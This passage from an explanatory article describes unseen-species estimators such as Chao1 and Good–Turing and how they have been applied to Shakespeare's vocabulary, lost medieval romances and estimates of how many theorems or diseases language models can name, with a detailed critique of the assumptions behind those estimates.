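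Wu and Yang's estimator relies on the minimum frequency, 1/k. It gives each observed item a weight, which is 1 for items seen often and is adjusted for rarer items to make up for those the sample missed. Items that never appeared get no weight. For an item with probability p, the average error is e^(−np) times a polynomial in p that must equal −1 at p = 0. Ideally the polynomial would be 0 for every item that exists, but a polynomial can't jump from −1 to 0. Because no item has a probability between 0 and 1/k, the polynomial can rise across that gap. Wu and Yang use Chebyshev polynomials because these stay closest to zero over the rest of the range. Without a minimum frequency, some items would always be rare enough for the estimator to miss almost entirely.

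### Why nobody knows the minimum for a language model

In the standard examples, the minimum frequency comes from the size of a finite collection. If an urn holds k balls, even the rarest color makes up at least 1/k of them. *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms* (Ferreira Pinto Jr. and Harms, 2024) uses the example of fish species in a lake, where k is the total number of fish. Even a general statistical paper on estimating properties of distributions, *Data Amplification* (2019), calls the assumption of a minimum frequency unrealistic.

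A language model has no fixed stock of answers comparable to the fish. When it lists theorems, the probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A name of five tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, comes up once in 10^15 attempts, which is as rare as each of the million extra items in the earlier example. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens create a minimum probability, but it is too low to be of much use. If the software drops every token with a probability below 1%, a five-token name that remains possible has a probability of at least 1 in 10 billion.

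If an evaluator draws tasks from a fixed log of a million user requests, every capability that the log calls for is needed in at least one request in a million. This minimum frequency puts an upper bound on the number of capabilities those requests call for, but the bound doesn't cover other capabilities that the model has and future users might need.

Without a minimum frequency, one can instead ask how many items cover most of the probability. Ferreira Pinto Jr. and Harms call the smallest number that covers all but a share ε the *effective support size*. The 2,000 items in the invented sample already cover about 94% of the original model's draws, so the effective support size for that coverage is at most 2,000. Covering 99% could take any number of items, because the invented counts don't rule out an unlimited number of very rare items among the rest.

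With more draws, the effective support size does become measurable. Wang (2026), in *Optimal Support Size Testing*, proved that on the order of N/(ε log N) draws are enough to produce a number with two properties. It doesn't exceed the true total, and if it is below N, that many items can cover all but ε of the probability. Both hold with a probability of at least two thirds, and no method can do the same with a sample that grows more slowly. The result doesn't yet provide a practical tool. Wang didn't try to optimize the constants in the proof, and with those constants, for any N below e^1023, the procedure just counts the distinct items seen.

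### The share and the number of losses

If the draws are a fair sample of users' requests, the missing mass also limits the share of ordinary use that depended on the unsampled lost items. The number of these items has no such limit. Fine-tuning could have removed a million items that users needed, in total, only once in a billion requests, and the sample would almost certainly look the same. Chao1 also gives no minimum for the losses, because the 750 or more unseen items may all have survived.

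The number of lost items does have an upper limit if we count only those above a chosen frequency, and this limit requires no assumption about the rarer items. Under the guaranteed bound, at most 111,000 of the unsampled lost items came up at least once per million requests.

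## Earlier uses on words, poems and lost books

Scholars have applied these estimators to Shakespeare's vocabulary, word sequences and medieval literature. In some cases they could compare an estimate with evidence they had not used to make it, such as a new text or an old library catalogue.

### Shakespeare's unused words

Efron and Thisted used a concordance of Shakespeare's known works, which contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different words. They counted each spelling as a different word, so "girl" and "girls" are two words. Of the different words, 14,376 appear once, 4,343 twice, 2,292 three times and 1,463 four times. The words that appear once, called singletons, make up nearly half of the vocabulary but only 1.6% of the total word count.

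Efron and Thisted first estimated how many new words a second body of Shakespeare's work, the same size as the first, would contain. The Good–Toulmin series gives 11,430, with a standard error of about 178. Fisher's older formula, which fits a curve to the whole spread of word frequencies, gives 11,483. Good–Toulmin assumes no particular curve, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring, although both methods use the same counts.

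Efron and Thisted also searched by computer for the frequency distributions that would give the fewest and the most new words while still roughly reproducing the counts. The range was 11,205 to 11,732 new words for a second body of work as large as the first, and 34,640 to 86,600 for ten times as much text. With still more text, the upper figure rises without limit, while the lower one levels off at 35,554. Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that he never used, which would bring his vocabulary to more than 66,000. When they allowed the counts twice as much random error, the minimum fell to 30,845. Chao1 gives only 23,793, because it uses just the first two counts.

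Neither figure can be checked, because nobody has found a second body of Shakespeare's work and no record exists of every word he knew. In 1985, however, a much smaller test seemed possible.

### A newly found poem

That year the scholar Gary Taylor announced that he had found a 429-word poem, "Shall I die?", in a manuscript volume that attributed it to Shakespeare. Thisted and Efron published a statistical test of the attribution in 1987, and *Statistics [02]: Shakespear’s New Poem* (2021) reproduces their tables. If Shakespeare wrote the poem, the expected number of words that appear nowhere in his known works is 14,376 × 429/884,647, or 6.97. The poem has nine, which is well within the expected range because chance alone would typically move the count by about 2.6. Seven of the poem's words appear exactly once in the known works, compared with a predicted 4.21.

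The same comparison on poems of known authorship shows that a match is weak evidence of who wrote a poem. Here Thisted and Efron adjusted each prediction for the number of less common words in the poem. A poem by Christopher Marlowe had 10 new words against 10.1 expected, and one by Ben Jonson had 8 against 7.1. Two of the four Shakespeare poems fitted much worse, with 14 against 7.9 and 1 against 4.0. A better test covered all words Shakespeare had used fewer than 100 times and checked whether the gap between observed and predicted counts grew or shrank with a word's rarity. All four Shakespeare poems passed this test, as did "Shall I die?", while the poems by Marlowe, Jonson and John Donne failed.

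Thisted and Efron concluded that the new poem fitted Shakespeare's usage about as well as his own poems did. Nearly all scholars have since rejected the attribution. If they are right, the prediction of seven new words came close for a poem Shakespeare didn't write, so its success is weak evidence of the estimator's accuracy.

Valenza (1991), in *Are the Thisted-Efron authorship tests valid?*, ran the tests on more of Shakespeare's works. The results were consistent from play to play but not between his plays and his poems. The concordance consists mostly of plays, which makes it a doubtful basis for predicting the words in a poem, even one by the same author. The definition of an item also matters. *On the use of Thisted & Efron’s technique to determine authorship*, by Sams and Matthews, gives the example of the one-syllable word "pass'd" in "Shall I die?". Thisted and Efron classified it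 as "passed", which appears three times in the known works, although "pass'd" appears 45 times. The essay is an unfinished draft that Matthews later said had major errors, but this example does not depend on its mathematics.

### Word sequences missing from the training text

Before neural networks became the standard approach, many language models predicted the next word by counting short word sequences in a training text. Any training text lacks many valid sequences. Gale and Sampson point out that dividing an item's count by the sample size gives every unseen item a probability of zero. Because these models multiplied the probabilities of successive words, one unseen sequence would then give the whole sentence a probability of zero.

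The Good–Turing method avoids this by treating items seen only a few times as rarer than their counts suggest. Among individual words in Shakespeare, those seen once count as 2 × 4,343/14,376, or 0.60, appearances, and those seen twice count as 1.58. Across all words, these reductions free exactly f1/n of the probability, or 1.6%, for unseen words. A developer would do the same with word sequences and divide the freed share among the unseen ones, giving more to those made of common words.

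Here the number of possible unseen items has an upper limit, because the developer chooses the vocabulary. With 20,000 words there are 400 million possible two-word sequences. The developer can also easily check the estimate of the missing mass by setting aside part of the text before counting and seeing how often new sequences appear in it.

### Lost medieval literature

The closest precedent for estimating losses is *Forgotten Books*, in which Kestemont and colleagues studied medieval tales of heroes and knights, such as the King Arthur romances. They treated each work as a species and each surviving manuscript, whole or in fragments, as one sighting of it. A work is lost when no known manuscript of it survives. Many fragments survive only because people reused the parchment, for example to strengthen book spines or stiffen a bishop's miter.

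The researchers counted 799 surviving works in 3,648 manuscripts, in six languages. Of these works, 326 survive in a single manuscript and 143 in two. Chao1 therefore gives 326²/(2 × 143), or about 372 lost works. That makes about 1,170 original works, of which 68% survive, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 74%. Because Chao1 estimates a minimum number of lost works, the 68% is an upper limit on the share that survived. If another manuscript typical of those already known came to light, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that it contained an unknown work would be 326/3,648, or about 9%.

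No list of all medieval romances exists, so historians can't check the figure of 1,170. Library catalogues and other texts mention some lost works by title, but many more probably went unmentioned. The number of lost manuscripts is easier to compare with other evidence. Kestemont and colleagues estimated how many more manuscripts one would have to find before every lost work had turned up at least once, and took this as the number of lost manuscripts. It implies about 40,600 originals, of which 9.0% survive. Book historians had already searched for the books listed in medieval catalogues from the Holy Roman Empire and found that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts and 20% of expensive ones survive. The 7% is just below the confidence interval for the 9.0% estimate (7.5% to 10.7%), as one might expect if that estimate is an upper limit. The catalogues are an imperfect check because they come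 from well-protected collections, often leave out cheap books and cover far more than romances.

| Language | Surviving works | In one manuscript | In two manuscripts | Estimated lost works | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 78 | 49% | 7.5% |
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 110 | 39% | 4.9% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 193 | 54% | 5.4% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 34 | 79% | 14.5% |
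| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 35 | 77% | 16.9% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 44 | 81% | 19.2% |
| All six together | 799 | 326 | 143 | 372 | 68% | 9.0% |

The six separate estimates of lost works add up to 494, compared with 372 from the combined counts. With 494 lost works, only 62% of the original works would survive. The inequality behind Chao1 implies that the separate minimums always add up to at least the minimum from the combined counts, and to more whenever the ratio of f1 to f2 differs between groups. Someone sampling a language model could raise the minimum in the same way, by dividing the items into subjects and adding up the results. This also increases random error, since each estimate rests on smaller counts. The English figure, for example, uses 42 works that survive in one manuscript and only eight that survive in two.

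The languages also differ in how evenly scribes spread their manuscripts over the works. Suppose 100 works have 1,000 manuscripts between them, and each manuscript has a one in ten chance of surviving. If every work has ten manuscripts, about 35 works will disappear. If ten works have 91 manuscripts each and the other ninety have one each, about 81 will disappear. French literature was large but had many works with few copies, and Kestemont and colleagues argue that this made it more vulnerable. Irish and Icelandic manuscripts were spread more evenly, and about four fifths of the works in those languages survived. The researchers suggest that isolated societies spread copies more evenly, and their simulations of copying between people with few connections gave the same result. But they compared only six languages and estimated both the evenness and the losses from the same manuscript counts,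 so the pattern is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

Historians of lost books have only the surviving works, so any work missing from their sample is lost or not yet found. In fine-tuning, an item missing from a sample of the original model may still be present in the tuned one. Chao1 therefore gives a minimum number of losses for books but not for fine-tuning.

### When copies come from copies

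A serious objection to *Forgotten Books* is that manuscripts did not survive as independent random draws. Scribes made new copies from old ones, so popular works multiplied, while a work that lost its only manuscript could never be copied. A library fire could also destroy many manuscripts at once. Kestemont and colleagues reply that Chao1 allows for any distribution of manuscripts among works, so it should still work when some kinds of document survive better than others. That answers the objection about unequal chances of survival, but not the one about copying.

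If no manuscript had ever been destroyed, some works would still exist in only one or two copies because scribes had rarely copied them. Chao1 would then give a positive estimate of lost works although there were none. Even when manuscripts do perish independently, Chao1 can overestimate the losses if the works had few copies to begin with. If every work had two manuscripts, the estimate would average about twice the true number of lost works, and with ten manuscripts each it would be about a ninth too high. Differences between works in the number of copies, however, lower the estimate. The 68% is therefore a reliable upper limit only if most works once had a fair number of manuscripts. The researchers estimated an average of about 35, but many works must have had far fewer. A language model can produce the same item any number of times, so the overestimate caused by having few copies doesn't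 arise there.

A rival approach simulates the copying. In *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts*, Camps and Randon-Furling (2022) start each work with a single manuscript. In each time step of about three months, every existing manuscript has a small chance of being copied and a small chance of perishing. Copying stops after 250 simulated years, and for another 250 years manuscripts can only perish. A work becomes extinct when its last manuscript perishes. The researchers repeat the simulation with many combinations of copying and loss rates and look for those that reproduce what survives today, including the manuscript family trees that scholars have drawn from shared copying errors.

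Simulations of this kind, called birth-and-death models, need realistic loss rates. Camps and Randon-Furling cite an estimate that western Europe lost about a quarter of its manuscripts per century, ranging from 11% in the ninth century to 32% in the fourteenth and fifteenth. For some early printed books from Venice, historians know how many copies the printer made, so they can measure the loss directly. It ranges from 73% for a legal text on parchment to 99.3% for popular tales of chivalry. Manuscript scholars lack outside records like these print runs, and the differences among the Venetian books show that a loss rate from one kind of book can be badly wrong for another.

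Birth-and-death models and the unseen-species method gave similar results for medieval French literature, but their results differed when Guidi, Moins and Camps (2025) applied both to early Christian writings from Spain and Portugal in *Transmission and Survival of Iberian Patristic Texts (3rd–5th Centuries)*. The researchers found 61 prose texts in 794 manuscripts, with 16 texts in a single manuscript and four in two. Chao1, an unseen-species method, gives an estimate of at least 32 lost texts, so at most about two thirds survive. The birth-and-death approach suggests that the surviving share may be closer to 20%, which would mean about 240 lost texts.

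Guidi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the long period involved, since scribes kept copying these texts for about a thousand years after the last was written. In that time a text tends either to disappear or to multiply, so few surviving texts have only one or two manuscripts. Chao1 relies on those few texts, so it can miss a large early loss. The simulation is also imperfect, because it keeps the rates of copying and destruction constant for centuries and reproduces the most successful texts poorly. There is no independent list of the original texts to show which estimate is better.

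Very small samples can make these estimates unstable. Macedo (2025), in *Modeling the Invisible*, studied chivalric works in Castilian, Portuguese and Catalan, and found 23 works in about 45 manuscripts. Chao1 estimates a total of about 54 works, which implies that roughly 40% survive. For Castilian alone, however, it estimates more than 60, which is higher than the total for all three languages, with a confidence interval that extends beyond 170. The estimates suggest heavy losses but are too unstable to show how heavy. Macedo left out works known only from titles or mentions in old inventories, because these sources overrepresent royal and church libraries. Those titles could still provide a partial check, since each one without a surviving manuscript is a lost work that the estimate should cover.

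### Facts seen once in training

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues use singletons to predict a model's errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts, the way it can work out a sum it has never seen, so it can only guess if the date never appeared in training.

In their theorem, the *singleton rate* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. By the Good–Turing argument, this is roughly the probability that a new question from the same source concerns a fact absent from the training data. The theorem applies to a *base model*, one that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is no lower than the singleton rate minus three correction terms.

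The first correction is 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, which for a birthday is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The second allows for chance in the training sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The third measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the data. Pretraining rewards a good match, so for a base model this correction should be small. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, one should therefore expect a base model to give a wrong date at least about 20% of the time.

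The errors arise because a base model imitates its training text, which usually states a date and seldom admits ignorance. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it was unsure could make fewer errors than the theorem's minimum, but its probabilities would no longer match the training text. Fine-tuning can teach a model to do this, so the minimum does not apply to tuned models.

Anyone with access to the training data could test the prediction by counting the singletons and comparing the model's answers with public records of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove the theorem but do not report such a count. The proof also assumes independent training examples, but facts are copied between websites much as scribes copied manuscripts. If one source gives a birthday and fifty other pages repeat it, the date is not a singleton. Widespread copying could make the singleton rate low even when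 the training data lack a large share of the birthdays people ask about.

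## Counting what a language model knows, and the assumptions this takes

Researchers can give a language model the same request repeatedly and collect as many responses as their budget allows. They can also check a prediction by sampling further, which is impossible with Shakespeare's works. Li and colleagues used repeated sampling to estimate how many theorems and diseases nine language models could name. Their method, KnowSum, worked well when they checked it against further samples up to three times the size of the original. However, their main results extrapolate to a hundred times the original sample size, where the estimate depends heavily on a setting they chose.

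### From answers to an estimated total

KnowSum starts by sending a model the same request many times. For theorems, Li and colleagues asked each model 30,000 times for 20 names, telling it to aim for variety and include rare ones. They sampled at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens. For diseases, they asked 3,000 times for 50 names. Complete answers would contain 600,000 theorem names and 150,000 disease names.

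A program then removes invalid names. It looks up each theorem in Wikipedia, MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications) and ProofWiki (a collection of proofs), in that order, and stops at the first match. It looks up each disease in the Human Disease Ontology, which gives every disease an identifier and lists its synonyms. It then merges names that lead to the same page or identifier and counts how often each item appeared, which gives f1, f2 and so on.

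Finally, KnowSum predicts how many new items would turn up if someone sent t times as many further requests. It uses the Good–Toulmin series with Efron and Thisted's coin-toss smoothing:

number of new items ≈ h1·f1 − h2·f2 + h3·f3 − ... ± hk·fk,

where hs is t^s times the probability of at least s heads in k tosses, each landing heads with probability 1/(1 + t). Items seen more than k times have no effect on the prediction, so k acts as a cut-off. Li and colleagues chose k from 6, 8 and 10 according to how well each predicted held-out answers, and they set t at 100 throughout. The estimated total is the number of items seen plus the predicted number of new ones.

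| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named | Diseases named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
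| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

Li and colleagues conclude that, across all their experiments, models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. For theorems, however, seven of the nine models named at least 59% of the estimated total.

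The estimates also change how the models rank. GPT-3.5 named 166 more theorems than GPT-4o, but its estimated total is 125 lower. GPT-4o's frequency counts fall more steeply after f1, which raises the formula's estimate of how many theorems remain to be found. Li and colleagues find the new ranking plausible because GPT-4o was trained on more text. For diseases, DeepSeek-V3 moves from well behind Gemini 1.5 Flash to well ahead of it.

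### Three times the sample and a hundred times

To check the method, Li and colleagues treated a half, a third or a quarter of the answers as the sample (t = 1, 2 and 3, respectively) and predicted how many new theorems the rest would contain. They repeated this with 100 random shuffles of the answers, and the average predictions closely matched the true numbers for every model they tested. The same check on diseases gave similar results.

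This is good evidence for predictions up to t = 3. At t = 100, the prediction concerns another three million requests for theorems that nobody sent, and theory gives it little support. The logarithmic limit on smoothed estimators, described earlier, puts the relative error with n draws at about n^(−1/t), on a scale where 1 is the square of the largest possible number of new items. With 600,000 draws, the error is 0.01 at t = 3 and 0.88 at t = 100. Reducing it to 0.1 at t = 100 would take 10^100 draws.

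Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates hardly rose beyond about t = 80. If the estimates level off, it is tempting to conclude that the model has almost run out of theorems. But the formula levels off whatever the model knows. For large t, the chance of at least s heads in k tosses is close to C(k,s)/t^s, where C(k,s) is the number of ways to choose s of the k tosses. Multiplying by t^s cancels the t, and the prediction approaches

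k·f1 − C(k,2)·f2 + C(k,3)·f3 − ... ± fk.

With k = 8, the limit is 8f1 − 28f2 + 56f3 − 70f4 + 56f5 − 28f6 + 8f7 − f8. The weight on f1 is 7.57 at t = 80 and 7.65 at t = 100, and it never exceeds 8.

The invented sample from earlier, with 2,000 items of which 600 are singletons, shows the same effect. With four tosses, the formula predicts 1,372 new items at t = 100 and never predicts more than 1,400. A power law that fits the same counts about equally well predicts around 6,000 new items at t = 100 and 13,900 at t = 1,000, and keeps rising. We therefore can't tell from the levelling-off whether the model has nothing left to name or has an endless supply of rare items.

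The cut-off can also strongly affect how models compare. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave each model 340 biomedical questions and, for each correct answer, credited it with the subject keywords of the documents the question was based on. They used a cut-off of 6 for two models, 8 for six models and 10 for one. If every keyword had appeared only once, the formula would put the share seen at 14.7%, 11.6% and 9.5% for these cut-offs. The reported shares are 15% for both models with a cut-off of 6, 12–14% for the six with 8, and 10% for the one with 10. Llama 3 3B had only 4% more keywords than Qwen2.5 7B (1,653 against 1,585), but its estimated total is 33% higher (14,199 against 10,710). Most of that gap comes from using a cut-off of 8 for Llama and 6 for Qwen. Li and colleagues found that the totals for theorems were less sensitive to the cut-off.

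Some of the totals contradict each other. Li and colleagues counted theorems both alone and together with lemmas, laws, conjectures and other named results. They also counted all diseases and, separately, anatomical diseases, which affect a particular part of the body. A part can't be larger than the whole, but three of the 18 comparisons have it that way:

- Mistral 7B has an estimated 1,723 anatomical diseases and 1,276 diseases of all kinds.
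- DeepSeek-V3 has 241 theorems and 203 mathematical results of all kinds.
- Gemini 1.5 Flash has 515 theorems and 478 results of all kinds.

In a fourth comparison, Qwen2.5 7B supposedly has 95 anatomical diseases still to name but no diseases at all.

This can happen because the weights are large and alternate in sign. With k = 8 and t = 100, one additional item seen four times lowers the prediction by about 65. DeepSeek-V3 named 14 more items under the broader definition, and its estimated total fell by 38. Large weights also magnify chance variation. For a sample with five items at each count from one to eight, the formula predicts about five new items, with a standard error of about 236 even if the items' counts are independent. Li and colleagues' table of totals gives no margins of error, and the gap of 125 theorems between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 could easily be noise.

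The same data support a much firmer estimate of missing mass. GPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times, or 5.57% of its valid names, which implies about 536,000 valid names in total. These included 974 distinct mathematical results. Even if all 974 had been singletons, f1/n would be only 0.18%. Results GPT-4o had not yet named would therefore make up at most about 0.2% of its further valid names under the same prompt, however many such results there were. Mistral 7B gave only about 17,300 valid names, including 1,313 distinct results, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 7.6%. Because GPT-4o had been sampled so much more, t = 100 means 54 million further valid names for GPT-4o but only 1.7 million for Mistral.

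### An earlier estimate and a longer run

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made a similar long-range estimate two years before KnowSum, and then sampled far enough to test it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* studied how much training text a model can reproduce word for word. The researchers prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, had it generate a billion tokens in total, and counted the distinct 50-token strings that also occurred in the training data. The open model GPT-Neo 6B produced 591,475 of them.

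To estimate how many more there were, they applied Good–Turing repeatedly. They simulated drawing the next string, new or old, according to the Good–Turing probabilities, updated the counts as if the model had produced it, and drew again. For GPT-Neo 6B, this gave about 3.6 million strings, which they presented as a lower bound. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found more than 30 million, over eight times the estimate. They also report that this method gave better lower bounds than Chao1.

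Extrapolation also ranked two models in the wrong order. After a billion tokens, the smaller Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct strings than GPT-Neo 6B and had a higher estimated total, at 4.4 million. In the longer run, Pythia's rate of new strings fell faster, and GPT-Neo 6B overtook it. KnowSum's revised rankings could be wrong in the same way, and nobody has done the longer run that would test them.

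### Twenty names in one answer

The standard formulas require independent samples. Separate requests to an unchanged model are independent, but the 20 names in one answer are not, partly because one unusual theorem may lead to others from the same field. If one answer lists 20 theorems from a specialty that appear in no other answer, f1 rises by 20. With k = 8 and t = 100, this adds about 153 to the predicted number of new theorems. The problem is worse for the 50-token strings, because a memorised passage of 100 tokens contains 51 overlapping strings that tend to appear together.

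If each whole answer counts as one draw, as Eriksson's approach to days of trapping suggests, an item's count is the number of answers that include it. Repeats within an answer do not affect when new items are discovered, so the evaluator can ignore them, but KnowSum counts them. GPT-3.5 mentioned the Pythagorean theorem 32,631 times in 30,000 answers, so at least 2,631 of those mentions are repeats. Counting repeats makes no difference for such a common theorem, but it does for a rare one that appears twice in one answer and in no other. KnowSum puts that theorem in f2 when it belongs in f1, which lowers the prediction by about 34 when k = 8.

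When each draw is a whole answer, f1 divided by the number of answers estimates how many new items the next answer will contain. With 600 singletons in 30,000 answers, for example, the evaluator can expect about one new item per 50 further answers.

When answers contain several items, the Good–Toulmin prediction remains correct on average because it depends only on how often each item appears, not on which items appear together. However, its error can be much larger. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 items and a second sample of the same size should add about 100. Eriksson's bound on the typical error is 33 items if every answer contains one item, and 198 if answers contain up to 20. In the worst case over all possible distributions, the squared error grows with the square of the number of items per answer.

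How close an experiment comes to these limits depends on how often items first appear in the same answer. Eriksson suggests counting the pairs that do. If there are few such pairs compared with the number of items, the dependence is negligible. With 20 names per answer there may be many, since the first answer alone creates 190. But most pairs arise early, because later answers seldom contain more than one new item. When the dependence is too strong to ignore, statisticians still have no satisfactory way to calculate a margin of error.

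An evaluator could avoid the difficulty by asking for one item at a time, but this may produce fewer rare items. Li and colleagues found more theorems, and estimated higher totals, when they asked for 20 names instead of 10.

### One theorem under two names

Merging errors affect the estimates mainly through the singletons. If a program fails to match an unusual name to a familiar theorem, it records a new item that has probably appeared only once. If this happens 100 times in the invented sample, the number of singletons rises from 600 to 700, and the estimated missing mass rises from 6% to 7%. Chao1's estimate of unseen items, which should be a lower bound, rises from 750 to 1,021. In KnowSum with k = 8 and t = 100, each false singleton adds almost nine items to the total, counting itself and 7.65 predicted items. A larger sample may not help, because naming errors grow in proportion to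 the number of draws, while true singletons usually become less frequent.

KnowSum can count one theorem as two when the theorem has two names. Wikipedia and ProofWiki have a page for each theorem, and alternative names often lead to the same page. For a match in MathSciNet, however, the program identifies the theorem by the search term, so two names for one theorem remain two items even after the program standardizes spelling and format. The program searches MathSciNet only when Wikipedia has no match, so these are likely to be obscure theorems, where a false singleton is hardest to notice.

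Merging too much instead makes the estimate too low, because singletons disappear when the program combines several rare diseases into one. For diseases, the program accepts a match when two names are at least 90% similar. "Maturity-onset diabetes of the young type 1" and "Maturity-onset diabetes of the young type 2" pass that test, although they are different diseases. This may be why Llama 3 3B appears to have named type 1 3,013 times in 3,000 answers, more often than any other disease.

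Open-ended answers have no catalogue that settles which ones count as the same item. Li and colleagues also asked models 1,000 times to describe a use for language models, and 1,000 times to imagine a language model's dream job. They converted each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, and merged answers whose lists were close enough. For most models, the answers seen made up about 23% of the estimated total. For six of the nine models, this share stayed between 20% and 25% when the researchers changed how close the lists had to be. That stability is less reassuring than it seems, because they used a cut-off of 6 for every model.

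Similarity also doesn't divide answers into separate groups. Answer A may be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are clearly different. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, avoids forming groups by estimating the probability that the next draw will resemble an item seen exactly k times, rather than be identical to one. The method removes each draw from the sample in turn and checks whether it resembles an item that appears exactly k times among the rest. Yi proves that, for a sample of size n and k up to n/2, the worst-case squared error is of order √k/n, the same order as for exact matches, however much the neighborhoods overlap. For k = 1 and 10,000 draws, the proven bound corresponds to a typical error of at most about 5 percentage points. But the result covers only resemblance to items already seen, so it gives neither the probability of something entirely new nor the number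 of different items still missing.

### Names that should not count

A language model can invent a plausible theorem name, and the same invented name is unlikely to come up twice, so any that pass verification tend to become singletons. Even a small error rate in verification could add many false items. If Mistral 7B gave all 600,000 names requested, about 583,000 failed verification. Wrongly accepting one in a thousand of these would have added about 580 false items, compared with the 753 theorems in the results. Nobody has measured the actual error rate, but the program did accept some names it shouldn't have. "List of Theorems" and "Theorem" were among Mistral's eight most frequent valid items and together made up almost 5% of its valid names.

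Verification can also reject real items. A theorem missing from all three sources doesn't count, even if the model could state and prove it. Such theorems are probably obscure, so excluding them removes singletons and lowers the estimate. The two kinds of error change f1 in opposite directions. An evaluator can't tell from the frequency counts alone which is larger, but can find out by checking random samples of the singletons and the rejected names by hand. Because the errors concentrate among the singletons, this is much less work than checking every item.

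A fixed catalogue sets an upper limit on the number of items, which the counts alone cannot do. The Human Disease Ontology has 11,872 entries, so no model can name more than 11,872 diseases under this test. The estimate for Llama 3 70B is 64% of that number. An evaluator could also ask the model about every entry in a catalogue of this size, which takes fewer questions than the 150,000 names Li and colleagues requested from each model. Extrapolation is more useful where no such list exists, but the answers are then also harder to verify and merge.

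A correct name shows only that the model can produce the name. Li and colleagues point out that knowing a theorem's name is not the same as understanding the theorem. Their disease prompt also asked for each disease's identifier, but the verification they describe checks only the name, so a model that gave the wrong identifier for every disease would still get full credit.

### What the prompt leaves out

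The estimated total applies to one prompt and one set of sampling settings. When Li and colleagues shortened the instructions, models named fewer distinct theorems and the estimated totals fell. The totals were also lower at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1, and when the software chose each token only from the most probable ones that together make up 90% of the probability. These changes affect how varied a model's lists are, but they don't alter its weights, so its knowledge stays the same.

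Differences in how much the models' lists vary explain some odd results in the table. Llama 3 3B, a small model, has an estimated total of 1,331 theorems, more than six times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Claude very probably knows more mathematics. Claude's lists vary less from one request to the next. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has the fewest theorems in the table, mentioned the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times in 30,000 answers. A model that gives nearly the same 20 names each time produces few singletons, and the formula can't distinguish a model that has no other theorems to offer from one that always lists the same ones first.

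If a prompt never leads the model to an item, that item adds nothing to f1 or to the missing mass, and no number of draws with that prompt would reveal it. An f1/n of 0.2% therefore estimates only how often the same prompt would produce something new. Other prompts may produce any number of other items.

Nasr and colleagues could measure part of this gap because earlier researchers had already tested GPT-Neo 6B directly for memorised passages. Those researchers gave the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it continued word for word, which it did for 5,010 passages in the comparison. Random prompting, with several hundred billion tokens of output, produced only 1,799 of these, or 36%. A longer run might have produced some of the other 3,211, but the direct test had found each of them with a single suitable prompt. Random prompting also produced 618 memorised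 passages that the direct test had missed.

Spreading the draws over many different prompts makes it less likely that an item is out of reach, provided someone thought of a prompt that leads to it. An item's frequency is then its average over the whole mixture of prompts, and the missing mass refers to that mixture. The prompts must stay in fixed proportions. If the evaluator starts with general requests and later turns to specialist ones, predictions from the early answers will be too low. Shuffling the answers before a held-out check, as Li and colleagues did, would hide this problem.

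### Skills without names

Theorems and diseases are unusually easy to count. Li and colleagues give proof techniques as a harder case. A difficult proof may combine several techniques, and a program can't easily identify them or tell where one ends and another begins. If the classification is fine enough, almost every proof uses its own technique. Nearly all items are then singletons, and the estimated missing mass is close to 100%, which reflects the classification more than the model.

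In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied an unseen-species estimate to short fragments that make a prompt work better, such as an instruction to use no filler words. They wanted to know how much a prompt would improve if it could draw on all the useful fragments, including those not yet found. They collected fragments from web pages, a language model's suggestions and the edits of an existing prompt-improvement program. Then they compared separate sampling runs to see how often the same fragments recurred, a method biologists call capture–recapture.

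The researchers estimated the total as the number of fragments seen plus f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), a variant of Chao1 that still works when f2 is zero. For the invented sample, it gives 746 unseen items instead of 750. They then fitted a curve to the improvement from the fragments they had and extended it to the estimated total. On held-back fragments, the curve's median error was about 0.02 on the benchmark's score when predicting up to eight fragments ahead.

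Spangher and colleagues state several limits. Each source supplies its fragments as a batch, so the draws are not fully independent. The estimated total is a lower bound, and it covers only what these particular sources would eventually supply. In the three collections whose origins they list, web pages contributed nothing, and in one the language model had suggested 60 of the 68 fragments. An undiscovered fragment could be far more valuable than any known one. The researchers tried to estimate how likely that is from the largest effects they had seen, but the fit failed. The count excludes features such as tone, which do not divide into fragments.

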